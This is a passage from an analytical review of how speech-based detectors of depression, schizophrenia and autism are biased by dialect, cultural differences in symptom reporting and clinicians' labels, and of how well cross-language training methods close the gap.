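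Karlin and colleagues conclude that the detector performed consistently across subgroups. As part of their evidence, they report an AUC of 0.81 in the held-out calls for both sexes, all three age bands and all four levels of vulnerability. Nine groups of such different sizes would almost never produce the same figure, so they probably repeated the overall AUC in every row. If so, these figures do not show whether the detector flags people equally well in rich and poor areas.

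Regional accents are another gap in the data. *Responsible development of clinical speech AI*, a review, cites a finding that 71% of the training data for published clinical AI models came from California, Massachusetts and New York, and that 34 states contributed none. That figure covers all kinds of clinical AI, but it probably matters most for speech models, because regional accents affect speech recordings and not, for example, chest X-rays. *Using voice and speech data in healthcare*, a review of ethical and legal issues, describes gender and racial disparities as an unexplored area of voice research.

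### From a wrong transcript to a wrong score

Detectors that analyse words usually depend on speech recognition software. In a 2020 study by Koenecke and colleagues, cited in *Racial and Ethnic Biases in Computational Approaches to Psychopathology* (Hitczenko, Cowan and colleagues, 2021), such software made twice as many errors for Black speakers as for White speakers. Developers have since replaced those systems, so the gap may be different now.

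The usual measure of transcription errors is the word error rate, the number of words the software replaced, dropped or added, divided by the number of words the person said. Suppose a speaker of African American English says "I be up all night thinking", where "be" means that this happens regularly. Software trained mostly on other kinds of English might transcribe this as "Abby up all night thinking". It has replaced one word and dropped another out of six, so the word error rate is 2/6, or 33%.

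The mistake removes the only "I" in the sentence, so a depression detector that counts first-person words would calculate their share as 0% instead of the correct 17%.

It also changes the coherence score, which measures how similar neighbouring sentences are in meaning. Suppose the next sentence is "My mind won't slow down", and the software uses only content words, gives each one two numbers, and averages these numbers within each sentence.

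| Step | Correct transcript | Wrong transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Content words, first sentence | night (0.9, 0.1), thinking (0.8, 0.2) | Abby (0.1, 0.9), night (0.9, 0.1), thinking (0.8, 0.2) |
| Average, first sentence | (0.85, 0.15) | (0.60, 0.40) |
| Content words, second sentence | mind (0.9, 0.2), slow (0.7, 0.2) | The same |
| Average, second sentence | (0.80, 0.20) | (0.80, 0.20) |
| Similarity of the two averages | 1.00 | 0.94 |

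One wrong name makes the speaker look both less depressed and less coherent. The vectors are invented, and one such error would hardly matter in a long interview. The effect depends on how often errors affect the words a detector uses. Random errors mostly add noise and make the detector less accurate, but errors that occur mainly in one dialect's grammar shift the scores of everyone who speaks it.

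Researchers could measure how speech recognition errors affect a diagnosis by scoring the same recordings from human and automatic transcripts and comparing the change in each dialect group. Karlin and colleagues used automatic transcripts, so their results include any harm from these errors but can't be used to measure it.

### Short sentences that look like disorder

Even a perfect transcript can produce a biased score. In *Automated coherence measures fail to index thought disorder*, Hitczenko, Cowan and colleagues (2021) used professional transcripts of speech from 77 people aged 16 to 30 from the Chicago area. Of these, 36 were at high risk of psychosis, meaning they had mild versions of its symptoms, and 41 were healthy. Each person told four stories from their life, such as one about a challenge they had overcome.

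The researchers computed coherence in 13 ways used in earlier work. The high-risk group scored significantly lower on three of them, but none of the differences remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Within the high-risk group, one of these three scores was almost unrelated to how disorganised clinicians had judged the person's communication (a correlation of −0.08). The same score was closely related to sentence length, with a correlation of 0.66 across all 77 people.

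Arithmetic explains much of this. Suppose every word's vector has two parts, one that all English words share and one of its own that points in a random direction. Let the shared part have a squared length of 1 and the word's own part a squared length of 6. When the software averages n words, the shared part stays the same, while the random parts largely cancel and their squared length shrinks to 6/n. The similarity of two sentences made of n random words is then about:

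similarity = 1 / (1 + 6/n)

This gives 0.81 for 26-word sentences and 0.84 for 32-word sentences, so the longer sentences look more coherent although both are nonsense. In the real data, the high-risk group scored 0.81 on one of the three measures and the healthy group scored 0.82.

Hitczenko and colleagues ran a version of this test on their transcripts, replacing every word with a random one while keeping the sentence lengths, and repeated it 1,000 times. The healthy group scored as more coherent every time. Only 3.9% of the runs gave a gap larger than the real one, so what people said probably contributed to the real gap, along with sentence length.

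The lengths of 26 and 32 words in the example are the averages for the Black and White speakers in the study, respectively. The Black speakers scored as less coherent, whether or not they were at risk. When the researchers put sentence length, reading score and race into one model, only sentence length had a significant effect. In an editorial, Hitczenko and colleagues report that such software tended to rate Black participants with no symptoms as having disordered speech. They point out that Black Americans are already misdiagnosed with schizophrenia disproportionately often, so a tool like this could make the problem worse.

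The racial comparison includes few people, with only seven Black participants in the healthy group, and the researchers call for a larger study. The evidence for the link with sentence length is stronger because it comes from all 77 participants and the link has a clear mechanism.

Black speakers also made up about 37% of the high-risk group but 17% of the healthy group, so a measure that scores Black speakers lower for any reason will seem to detect some risk of psychosis in this sample. Researchers who don't balance race between patients and controls could make the same mistake without noticing.

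It is less clear that the software is misreading dialect. Hitczenko and colleagues recorded race and sentence length but did not measure how much African American English anyone used. The dialect can shorten sentences a little, as when "he's tired" becomes "he tired", but that would not account for a six-word difference. People also use shorter sentences when they are less at ease with an interviewer. Speech has no full stops, so sentence length also depends on where the transcriber ends each sentence. What people talk about may matter too. The editorial cites a study in which Black participants' life stories focused more on danger and adversity, and White participants' more on personal growth. A model trained mainly on White speakers could treat stories about danger and adversity as unusual.

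Later work has raised doubts about the measure itself. Nakamura and colleagues found that Japanese patients' words were more alike than healthy people's. The 2026 study *Reduced linguistic coherence in psychosis defies semantic similarity accounts* argues that similarity in meaning does not explain the loss of coherence in psychosis. If so, a coherence score based on similarity may be a poor sign of illness in any dialect, and correcting it for sentence length would remove one source of bias but not make it a good test.

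## Does the diagnosis itself mean the same thing across cultures?

A detector learns to predict a label, and the same label can mean different things in different populations. Cultures differ in how people express depression and in how they answer the same questionnaire, and clinicians may diagnose the same symptoms differently in different groups. Better microphones or encoders cannot remove the resulting errors, because they come from the labels used to train the detector.

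Suppose a person's voice implies a probability q of being ill. Suppose also that the people who label a corpus identify a share s of those who are ill and wrongly label a share f of those who are well. If these mistakes don't depend on how anyone talks, a detector trained on the corpus learns to output:

P(label) = s × q + f × (1 − q)

Suppose that 60% of people with a given voice are ill, and that labelling wrongly marks 5% of healthy people as ill. In a country where labelling identifies 90% of ill people, a detector trained on those labels outputs 0.56 for a speaker with this voice, so it flags the speaker at a cut-off of 0.5. In a country where labelling identifies half of ill people, the output is 0.32, so the detector does not flag a speaker with the same voice.

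### Headaches first, sadness when asked

In 1980 the American psychiatrist Arthur Kleinman interviewed 100 patients with neurasthenia at a psychiatric hospital in Hunan, China. Neurasthenia, or "weakness of nerves", was then a very common diagnosis there and covered exhaustion, poor sleep and aches. Kleinman concluded that 87 of the patients had depression by American criteria. But Ryder, Yang and Heine report in *Somatization vs. Psychologization of Emotional Distress* that 90% of the patients complained mainly of headaches, 78% of insomnia and only 9% of depressed mood. Researchers recording speech at that hospital would have found few patients diagnosed with depression, and might have put many depressed people in a comparison group.

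In a 1993 survey of 19,223 people in China, only 16 reported ever having had a mood disorder. *Unraveling Chinese talk about emotion* cites a much later estimate that 3.4% of people in China have major depression at some point in their lives, compared with 20.6% in the United States. The later Chinese rate is about 40 times the 1993 figure, probably more because of changes in how people are asked and how they answer than because of changes in illness.

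Kleinman had no Western patients for comparison. In 2008, the psychologist Andrew Ryder and colleagues compared 175 outpatients in Changsha, Hunan, with 107 Canadians of European descent in Toronto. The Chinese patients reported more bodily symptoms in interviews, but not on a questionnaire. The size of the cultural difference therefore depended partly on how the researchers asked about symptoms, so a speech corpus could show or miss it depending on the instrument used to label the data.

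Dere, Sun and colleagues (2013), in *Beyond “somatization” and “psychologization”*, analysed the same interviews symptom by symptom. When interviewers simply asked why patients had come, 56% of the Chinese and 49% of the Canadians mentioned depressed mood, a difference that could be due to chance. The Canadians mentioned hopelessness more often (8.4% against 1.1%). Some bodily symptoms were also more common in Toronto, where 18% reported sleeping too much, against 6% in Changsha.

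The Changsha patients came from the hospital where Kleinman had worked. The 9% and the 56% are not strictly comparable, because Kleinman counted chief complaints and the later study counted the first four problems each patient mentioned. Still, Dere and colleagues are probably right that the accepted way of describing distress there changed within a generation. If so, labels from the same hospital could mean different things in different decades.

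Some of the symptom differences they found may simply reflect who attends each clinic. The Canadian clinic specialised in depression and the Chinese one in "neurosis", and 64% of the Canadians met the criteria for a major depressive episode, against 50% of the Chinese.

The type of clinic also matters elsewhere. *Cultural Variations in the Clinical Presentation of Depression and Anxiety* (Kirmayer, 2001) points out that early research compared Chinese patients in general care with Americans in mental health clinics, who had already accepted that their problem was psychological. Dere and colleagues summarise a study of 1,146 patients in 14 countries that found a similar balance of bodily and psychological symptoms everywhere. Patients were more likely to lead with bodily complaints where they had no regular doctor.

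Kirmayer's team studied 700 patients at family medicine clinics in Montreal. Most patients, whatever their background, told the doctor only about physical symptoms. The table covers the patients who had major depression or panic disorder according to a separate diagnostic interview.

| What the patient did | Share of patients | Recognised by the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Raised an emotional or social problem | 15% | 77% |
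| Named a possible psychological cause when asked | 34% | 52% |
| Accepted one only when prompted | 26% | 38% |
| Rejected any psychological cause | 25% | 23% |

Overall, the doctors recognised about 45% of these patients. If researchers labelled patients from the doctors' records, more than half of the ill people would count as healthy. The patients who raised an emotional problem unprompted made up 15% of the ill but would make up about 26% of those labelled ill. A word-based detector trained on these labels would learn to look for talk about feelings, and would miss the same patients the doctors missed.

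### Signs that the criteria leave out

Diagnostic criteria may fit some populations better than others. *How is depression experienced around the world?* (Haroz, Ritchey and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 138 studies, covering 77 nationalities or ethnic groups, in which people described depression in their own words. Only seven of the 15 features mentioned most often are among the criteria for major depression in the current American diagnostic manual.

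This matters for detectors built around the criteria. Aleagha and colleagues describe a detector that first looks for PHQ-9 symptoms in a person's social media posts and then predicts depression from those symptoms. Such a detector can work in any language for which someone builds a symptom finder, but it will miss any symptom the questionnaire omits.

People rarely mentioned slowed or agitated movement in the studies Haroz and colleagues reviewed, although slow speech is one of the main signs that voice detectors use. Depressed people outside the West may still speak slowly without noticing it. The multilingual smartphone study found that worse symptoms went with slower reading in Britain, Spain and the Netherlands.

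Muted emotion may be a less general sign of depression. Dere and colleagues describe experiments in which people watched emotional film clips. Depressed Americans of European descent responded less than non-depressed ones, while depressed Asian Americans responded as much as non-depressed Asian Americans or more. One explanation is that depression makes it harder to follow the norms of one's own culture, whether they favour openness or restraint. If the same is true of the voice, a detector that has learned to associate a flat voice with depression would tend to miss depressed people from cultures that value restraint. However, the experiments did not measure speech, and the patients in Changsha reported more loss of emotional response than the Canadians did, which fits the explanation poorly.

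### Answering the same questionnaire

Translating a survey question can change its meaning. Selim (2010), in *Cultural Dimensions of Depression in Bangladesh*, interviewed people in two villages and found that hardly anyone recognised *bishonnota*, the literal Bengali word for depression, which an earlier survey had used. People called the condition *chinta rog*, "worry illness", and described bodily symptoms first, then sadness when asked further.

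An expression for depression used in one culture may not be understood the same way in a neighbouring one. According to *Understanding Depression Symptom Heterogeneity in South Asian Minority Groups*, South Asians often describe depression in terms of the heart. But when researchers asked clinic patients in Yangon, Myanmar, about a weak or painful heart, the patients thought the questions were about medical problems.

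Researchers check a questionnaire by testing for measurement invariance, the property that two people with the same level of depression have the same chance of giving each answer, whatever group they belong to. A common test assumes that each answer depends on a hidden level of depression:

inclination to report symptom j = λⱼ × depression + error

The loading λⱼ measures how strongly the symptom rises with depression. A person's answer moves from "not at all" to "several days" when their inclination to report the symptom passes a threshold, and the higher answers have their own thresholds. Researchers constrain more and more of the loadings and thresholds to be equal across groups and check whether the model still fits.

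| Level of invariance | What must be equal | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions belong together | Sleep and appetite form a separate cluster in one group |
| Metric | The loadings | Fatigue rises with depression in one group but hardly in another |
| Strong | The thresholds as well | Equally depressed people report more fatigue in one group |
| Strict | The size of the errors as well | One group's answers to a question are more erratic |

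In *Measurement invariance testing of the PHQ-9 in a multi-ethnic population in Europe*, Galenkamp, Stronks and colleagues (2017) tested the questionnaire on 23,182 adults in Amsterdam of Dutch, South-Asian Surinamese, African Surinamese, Ghanaian, Turkish or Moroccan origin. The PHQ-9 passed at all four levels of invariance for both men and women. It also passed when they compared people of Turkish origin who answered in Turkish with those who answered in Dutch, and Ghanaians who answered in English with those who answered in Dutch. This is good evidence that the questions work together in the same way across different groups in one city.

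An earlier Dutch study had found a partial failure in men of Surinamese origin on the question about "moving or speaking so slowly that other people could have noticed", or being unusually restless. Surinamese men needed to be more depressed than Dutch men before they reported this symptom. Galenkamp and colleagues split the question in two after people had trouble answering it in a trial run, which may be why the problem did not recur. This is the only PHQ-9 question that asks about speech, so a failure on it would directly affect the link between voice and label.

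Studies in Peru also support the questionnaire, but most test only whether it works similarly for different groups of Peruvians. *Valid group comparisons can be made with the Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9)* found that it did so across sex, age, education and other characteristics in 30,449 people. *Cultural adaptation to quechua and psychometric analysis of the patient health questionnaire* found that it worked similarly across three varieties of Quechua in 970 adults. Neither result shows that a given score means the same for a Quechua speaker as for an English speaker.

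Invariance tests also can't detect when people in one group understate every symptom to a matching degree, because the relationships between the questions stay the same. The group just appears less depressed. Galenkamp and colleagues therefore go slightly too far when they infer that the differences between their groups are real. Those differences are large, with 26.4% of women of Turkish origin scoring 10 or more, against 8.5% of women of Dutch origin. An interview study in the Netherlands supports their conclusion, as it also found more depression in people of Turkish origin. But other researchers found that five questions in that type of interview worked differently for Turkish and Dutch respondents.

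### One cut-off, two levels of illness

Two equally depressed people in two imaginary countries, A and B, fill in the PHQ-8. People in Country B are more reluctant to admit to emotional symptoms, so the person there answers one step lower on three of the questions.

| Question | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of interest | 2 | 1 |
| Low mood | 2 | 1 |
| Poor sleep | 2 | 2 |
| Tiredness | 2 | 2 |
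| Appetite | 1 | 1 |
| Feeling like a failure | 1 | 0 |
| Poor concentration | 1 | 1 |
| Slowness or restlessness | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 8 |
| Label at a cut-off of 10 | Depressed | Not depressed |

If everyone near the cut-off in Country B loses three points in this way, a score of 10 there corresponds to 13 in Country A. Suppose each country has 1,000 adults, with 50 ill enough to score 10 to 12 in Country A and another 50 ill enough to score 13 or more there. A cut-off of 10 then labels 100 people as depressed in Country A and 50 in Country B.

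A detector that learned Country A's standard perfectly would flag the same 100 people in Country B, but only 50 of them are labelled depressed there, so its F1 would fall from 1 to 0.67. A detector trained in Country B and tested in Country A would miss half of the people labelled depressed, and its F1 would also be 0.67. Readers could easily blame the language for those scores. An invariance test should detect this bias because it affects only three of the eight questions, but it would miss a similar understatement of all eight.

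### When clinicians diagnose differently

Using clinicians' diagnoses avoids these problems with questionnaires but introduces clinicians' own errors. *The weaponization of medicine* reports that Black Americans are 2.4 times as likely as White Americans to have a diagnosis of schizophrenia, and cites other work that puts the ratio between three and four for the wider group of related disorders. It attributes part of the gap to overdiagnosis and misdiagnosis. *Examining racial disparity in psychotic disorders related ambulatory care visits* reports that Black patients made 24% of American office visits for schizophrenia between 2010 and 2015. Black people make up about 13% of the American population.

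Some of the difference may be real, since poverty, trauma and discrimination could all raise the risk of psychosis. *The weaponization of medicine* cites a national survey in which 15.3% of Black and 9.7% of White Americans had ever had a disorder with psychotic symptoms, a ratio of about 1.6. This is smaller than the ratio in diagnoses, as expected if clinicians were adding to a real difference, although the survey and the diagnoses do not cover exactly the same conditions.

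In autism, missed diagnoses are the more common error. *An Examination of Racial Bias in Scoring the Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule* reports that the median age of diagnosis in the United States is four years and one month, while Black children are diagnosed at about five years and four months, nearly three and a half years after their parents first became concerned. *The Diagnosis of Autism* notes that children from minority groups more often receive another diagnosis first, such as ADHD or conduct disorder. A speech corpus recorded before these children's autism was diagnosed would put them in the wrong group.

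Since 2020, American surveys have found a higher prevalence of autism in Black and Asian children than in White children, so the shortage of diagnoses in these groups may be shrinking. *Prior Diagnoses and Age of Diagnosis in Children Later Diagnosed with Autism* even found that Black children were diagnosed about six months earlier than White children. But Black children made up 14% of its autistic sample, compared with 28% of the Black and White children on the same public insurance programme. The researchers suspect that the Black children in the sample were mainly those with obvious signs. If clinicians never identify the subtler cases, the average age of diagnosis is lower because it leaves those children out.

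### How a detector learns the mistake

Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 Black and 1,000 White patients, and 100 in each group have schizophrenia. The clinicians correctly diagnose all 200, but they also diagnose schizophrenia in 60 Black patients who instead have a mood disorder with psychotic symptoms. They correctly diagnose White patients with the same symptoms.

A detector trained on these diagnoses can learn the difference without data on race, because speech carries accent and dialect. It only has to learn that the same symptoms get different labels in different dialects. The table compares a detector that copies the clinicians perfectly with one that recognises schizophrenia perfectly.

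| Detector | Patients | Flagged | Sensitivity, judged by the diagnoses | Flagged patients who really have schizophrenia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the clinicians | White | 100 | 100% | 100% |
| Copies the clinicians | Black | 160 | 100% | 62.5% |
| Recognises the illness | White | 100 | 100% | 100% |
| Recognises the illness | Black | 100 | 62.5% | 100% |

The biased detector gets a perfect score, and the accurate one seems to miss more than a third of the Black patients. Testing on new speakers doesn't reveal the problem, because the same clinicians labelled them. Comparing the groups is also misleading, since the biased detector looks equally good for both and the accurate one looks unfair. Real detectors are far less precise, but training on these labels biases them in the same direction, and testing against the labels raises their scores for it. If the software also scores a dialect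 as disordered, as coherence measures may do with shorter sentences, its mistakes will match the clinicians' and seem to confirm their diagnoses.

With autism, the same process hides missed cases. If clinicians have diagnosed 50 of 100 autistic children in a group, a detector that finds only those 50 has a measured sensitivity of 100% but a true sensitivity of 50%. A detector that found all 100 would appear to raise 50 false alarms.

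### Testing against more than the label

A high score against a biased label is not evidence of accuracy. Researchers need at least one test that doesn't depend on the process that produced the labels. New clinicians who don't know the original diagnosis could interview a sample of the patients, or researchers could follow patients long enough to see whether the diagnosis holds. Blind interviews would not remove a bias that the new clinicians share with the original ones.

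Another option is to measure how well people manage in daily life. Haroz, Bass and colleagues (2017) did this with 147 clinic patients in Yangon in *Development and cross-cultural testing of the International Depression Symptom Scale (IDSS)*, using a new questionnaire they had built from symptoms reported around the world. Local psychiatrists interviewed the patients, who also rated their difficulty with ordinary tasks that earlier research had identified as important to Burmese men and women. Adding the new questionnaire to age, suicidal thoughts and the PHQ-9 improved the prediction of these difficulties, so the PHQ-9 had left out something that affected people's lives. Developers could test speech detectors in the same way, by checking whether people flagged by the detector but missed by the questionnaire struggle more in daily life than people flagged by neither.

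Such a check would also help interpret results that look fair. Mazur and colleagues' commercial voice detector did about as well for Black as for White speakers when judged by the PHQ-9. This shows equal accuracy only if the PHQ-9 measures depression equally well in both groups. The Amsterdam results make this assumption more plausible, but they come from other ethnic groups in another country.

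## Can training methods close the gap?

Nobody has yet shown that a training method closes the gap between languages for depression, schizophrenia or autism. When no speaker appears in both the training and test data, the more elaborate methods gain little, and the best-known recent one performed worse than a simple linear classifier. The simplest remedy, recording and labeling local patients, has the best evidence. The most promising shortcut is to train on emotional speech, because emotion is much easier to label than depression.

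### Adding English to the local data

Mixed-language training needs labelled speech from the new language, so it is only worth doing if it beats training on that speech alone. Pattanayak and colleagues compared both methods and zero-shot transfer on their ten Mandarin test speakers. The table gives F1 for the smaller encoder.

| Method | Trained on English | Trained on Mandarin | Trained on both |
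|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.213 | 0.463 | 0.467 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.236 | 0.476 | 0.486 |
| Recurrent network | 0.545 | 0.286 | 0.333 |
| Contrastive network | 0.332 | 0.515 | 0.488 |
| Same network, no contrastive training | 0.206 | 0.531 | 0.498 |

Four of the five methods did much better when trained on both languages than on English alone, but nearly all of that gain came from the Mandarin speech. Adding English to Mandarin changed F1 by less than 0.05 for every method, raising it for three and lowering it for two. Mixing the languages lowered F1 on the English test speakers for all five methods, by 0.06 to 0.19. Part of that loss is probably because the researchers discarded English clips to match the smaller amount of Mandarin.

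Hang Chen's thesis supports the same conclusion, although its random splitting of clips inflates the scores. Its mixed-language detector reached an F1 of about 0.92 on Mandarin and 0.65 on English, while detectors trained on one language reached 0.95 and 0.74. Chen concludes that mixing improves generalisation, but this is true only compared with zero-shot transfer.

### Covariance alignment

A classifier trained on English embeddings can misread Mandarin ones if the two sets have different statistical patterns. Covariance alignment trains the network to make the patterns match. The usual loss, known as CORAL, is:

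L = ‖C_E − C_M‖² / (4d²)

Here d is the number of features, C_E and C_M are the tables of covariances between features in English and Mandarin, and ‖·‖² adds up the squared differences between matching cells. Suppose there are two features, loudness and speaking rate, each with a variance of 1 in both languages. If their covariance is 0.6 in English and 0.2 in Mandarin, two cells differ by 0.4 and the loss is 0.32 / 16, or 0.02. Training lowers this loss along with the classification error on English speakers. The method is attractive because it doesn't need diagnoses for Mandarin speakers.

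The formula also doesn't address two problems. If a different microphone shifts every Mandarin embedding by the same amount, the covariances and the loss stay the same, but the shift can make a detector flag everybody or nobody. Subtracting each language's average embedding first would fix this. The second problem is harder, because the loss could be just as low if the network aligned depressed English speakers with healthy Mandarin speakers instead of depressed ones.

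Qin and colleagues applied the idea to the English DAIC-WOZ interviews and the Mandarin MODMA corpus in their Deep Covariance Alignment Network (DCAN). They lowered the audio's sampling rate to 1,000 Hz, which keeps only frequencies below 500 Hz. This preserves pitch but removes most of what distinguishes one vowel from another. DCAN correctly classified 88.7% of the English samples and 81.1% of the Mandarin ones, and beat other transfer methods by 4%.

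As Pattanayak and colleagues point out, the study split its data by sample rather than by speaker, so speaker leakage may have inflated these scores. How much it raised the 81.1% depends on whether DCAN also trained on Chinese diagnoses, since a model can't memorise diagnoses that aren't in its training data. Regardless of leakage, the 4% advantage amounts to only about two people in a corpus of 52. There is still no good estimate of how much covariance alignment helps with new Mandarin speakers.

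### Contrastive alignment

Supervised contrastive learning does use the diagnoses. The network turns each clip into a list of 128 numbers, z, scaled so that the similarity of two clips, zᵢ · zⱼ, lies between −1 and 1. For a clip i, the loss is:

Lᵢ = −(1/|P|) Σₚ log [ exp(zᵢ · zₚ / τ) / Σₐ exp(zᵢ · zₐ / τ) ]

The lower sum covers all the other clips in the batch. The outer sum covers P, the clips that share clip i's diagnosis, whatever their language. The constant τ, set to 0.1, magnifies differences in similarity.

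Suppose clip i comes from a depressed English speaker, and the batch also has one depressed Mandarin clip (similarity to clip i of 0.2), a healthy English clip (0.5) and a healthy Mandarin clip (0.1). The loss is 3.07, which is high because the clip most similar to clip i has a different diagnosis. If training raises the depressed Mandarin clip's similarity to 0.6 and lowers the healthy English clip's to 0.3, the loss falls to 0.06. Pattanayak and colleagues gave this loss and the ordinary classification loss equal weight.

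In their test on all 52 Mandarin speakers, 23 of them depressed, the F1 scores imply the following counts.

| Method | F1 | Depressed found | Healthy wrongly flagged | AUC on clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 0.762 | 16 | 3 | 0.704 |
| Contrastive network | 0.640 | 16 | 11 | 0.654 |
| Same network, no contrastive training | 0.622 | 14 | 8 | 0.690 |

With contrastive training, the network identified two more depressed people but also wrongly flagged three more healthy ones, and its AUC fell. The training seems to have made the network more likely to flag people, but no better at distinguishing depressed from healthy speakers. The linear classifier identified as many depressed speakers with about a quarter as many false alarms. The paper also doesn't make clear whether the training data for this test included English. If not, the result is irrelevant to aligning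 languages.

Results on the ten test speakers, where training did include both languages, depend heavily on the settings. With the encoder's seventh layer, the contrastive network found four of the five depressed speakers, while the same network without contrastive training found one. With the ninth layer, the contrastive network found two and the other found four. The two languages also remained easy to tell apart after training. A simple classifier could identify a clip's language 84% of the time, down from 89% before training. Always guessing English would have been right 72% of the time.

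### Adversarial training

Domain-adversarial training punishes a network for keeping information that it shouldn't use. The network has three parts. One turns speech into features, one predicts depression from the features, and one tries to guess the speaker or corpus. The guesser learns to guess better, while the first part learns to minimise:

L_depression − λ × L_guesser

The minus sign penalizes the network for features that help the guesser. In practice, the software reverses the sign of the correction signal as it passes back from the guesser to the features.

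*Multimodal Domain Generalization for Depression Detection* tested this on interviews with 116 Italian speakers, 64 of them depressed. The guesser tried to identify the training speaker in each 30-second clip. With λ at 0.5, accuracy on new speakers rose from 90.7% to 93.2% and F1 from 0.909 to 0.942. That is about three more people classified correctly, which was not a statistically significant gain. The starting model was the best of 36 combinations of encoders and clip lengths on the same people, so both scores are probably a little high. A similar experiment in English by Yeh and colleagues gained only about three percentage points on new speakers.

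The Italian study tests transfer to new speakers, but only within Italian. To adapt the method to languages, researchers would have the guesser name the corpus instead of the speaker, which carries a risk that speaker guessing mostly avoids. If the features contain no trace of the corpus, the detector has to flag about the same share of people in each corpus, even if 30% of the English speakers and 50% of the Mandarin speakers are depressed. The Italian paper cites a 2025 cross-language study by Wang and colleagues that used this kind of training on voice alone, and lists its F1 on the Italian interviews as 0.79. That score alone does not show how much adversarial training contributed.

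### Experts and emotion

A mixture of experts adds up the weighted outputs of its separate models, the experts:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃

The weights add up to 1 and change from clip to clip. *Speech Enhancement using a Deep Mixture of Experts* (2017) describes the general design, in which a gating network sets the weights from the recording. When each expert is trained on its own corpus, the gate can give more weight to the expert whose training speech the clip most resembles. Suppose a Dutch clip gets weights of 0.6 for a German expert, 0.3 for an English one and 0.1 for a Mandarin one, and these experts estimate the probability of depression at 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. The combined estimate is 0.62. But a clip can also resemble a corpus because of its background noise, and the gate then gives more weight to the wrong expert.

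Hansen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Generalizable Speech Emotion Recognition Model Reveals Depression and Remission*, trained a mixture-of-experts model to tell happy from sad speech on three public collections of emotional speech, none of them in Danish or labelled for depression. They tested it on clinical interviews with 40 Danes in their first episode of depression and 42 healthy Danes. It separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.71 (95% interval roughly 0.60 to 0.82), one of the better zero-shot results for depression.

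The model could not distinguish the 25 patients recorded again in remission from the healthy group. This may reflect recovery, but the researchers had no repeat recordings of patients who had stayed ill, so it could also be that patients were more relaxed in the second interview. Removing background noise greatly changed the predictions. Hansen and colleagues caution that the model may not work beyond Germanic languages.

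The mixture of experts that Parola and colleagues tested for schizophrenia did no better than chance. Some of the same researchers worked on both studies, so a difference in skill is unlikely to explain the different results. A more likely explanation is that sad speech is a reasonable stand-in for depressed speech, while schizophrenia has no stand-in that researchers can collect cheaply.

Emotion research also provides the clearest evidence on how much local data adaptation needs. Halmai and Gosztolya (2026), in *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?*, trained a WavLM model on 104 hours of English podcasts to predict listeners' ratings of arousal (how energetic a speaker sounds), valence (how positive) and dominance. They then adapted it with between 1 and 20 hours of Taiwanese Mandarin and compared the adapted models with models trained only on Mandarin. They repeated each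 run with five random seeds.

With one or two hours of Mandarin, the adapted models beat the Mandarin-only ones on all three ratings. For arousal, 10 hours of adaptation gave a correlation of 0.62 with the listeners' ratings, slightly better than the 0.61 from 102 hours of Mandarin alone. For valence, which is closer to depressed mood, the adapted model needed 20 hours to match the Mandarin-only model's correlation of only 0.36.

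These hours aren't equivalent to hours of patient interviews. The two emotion corpora were built to the same protocol, which removes most of the differences that complicate depression research. Ten hours of the Mandarin corpus also contain 4,873 clips, each with its own ratings, while ten hours of interviews like the Italian ones would come from about 157 people, with one diagnosis each.

### Multilingual encoders

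Encoders pretrained on many languages might keep signs that an English-only encoder discards. You et al. built their M3L detector on Whisper for sound and XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, for words. They trained it on English (DAIC-WOZ) and Chinese (EATD) together, and then on just one of them. For the second step, they compared updating all 2.5 million of the detector's own weights with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes those weights and learns a small correction to them, here with 0.11 million parameters. The table gives F1 for their best way of combining sound and words.

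| Training | Tested on Chinese | Tested on English |
|---|---|---|
| Test language only | 0.83 | Not reported |
| Both languages | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Both, then LoRA on the test language | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Both, then all weights on the test language | 0.91 | 0.86 |

The Chinese column is the best evidence that foreign data can help, because it includes a detector trained on Chinese alone and the researchers split EATD by participant. But the gain from adding English is 0.04, and the test includes fewer people than its sample count suggests. Recall in that column moves in steps of 0.02, which implies about 50 depressed test samples, but the whole corpus has only 30 depressed people, so some must be counted more than once.

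The English gains are larger but harder to interpret. The recall figures are consistent with 12 depressed speakers, the number in DAIC-WOZ's development set, but not with the 14 in its test set. If the development set was used, the second step raised the number of depressed speakers detected from 11 to 12 and cut false alarms among the 23 healthy people from eight to four. Without an English-only detector for comparison, it is also possible that the second step only recovered performance lost through mixing, which lowered every English score in the WavLM study.

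It is unclear whether multilingual pretraining helps. Maji, Swain and colleagues trained separate voice-based depression detectors for English and Bengali, with 58 Bengali speakers, in *A Study on The Impact of Foundation Models on Automatic Depression Detection*. In English, the best Whisper encoder had an F1 of 0.69, and the best version of wav2vec 2.0, which was pretrained on English, had 0.61. In Bengali, the scores were 0.72 and 0.70. If Whisper did better because of its multilingual training, its advantage should have been larger in Bengali, but it was smaller. Maji and colleagues used MMS, Meta's model for more than a thousand languages, only to write transcripts, and its word error rate on English was twice Whisper's (29% against 14.5%).

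A text model made for the patient's language can be much more accurate than a multilingual one. In *Multimodal Domain Generalization for Depression Detection*, accuracy on the Italian interviews was 90.4% with an Italian version of BERT, 85.2% with a multilingual BERT and 67.9% with XLM-RoBERTa, all combined with the same audio features. Tests of the multilingual speech encoders MMS and XLS-R on depression in an unseen language are hard to find. Pattanayak and colleagues suggest MMS and XLSR-53, a forerunner of XLS-R, as next steps.

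### How much local data?

No study covered here measures how accuracy grows with the number of labelled local patients, so the available results give only a rough guide. The linear support vector machine of Pattanayak and colleagues was close to chance on ten Mandarin speakers after training on 31 others (AUC 0.54), but did fairly well when tested on one held-out speaker at a time, which left more people for training. De Boer and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.92 for schizophrenia with 284 Dutch speakers, and Di and colleagues reached 0.90 for depression after training on thousands of Chinese women. These results suggest that a few dozen speakers are too few and that a few hundred would be a sensible target.

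Testing also requires many speakers. A reliable estimate of sensitivity takes about 60 depressed speakers, so a clinic where one in ten people is depressed would have to record about 600. Recruiting patients directly is quicker, but the healthy speakers must then come from similar backgrounds and be recorded in the same rooms with the same microphones. In the Bengali corpus, the healthy speakers were all college students.

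### Moving the cut-off

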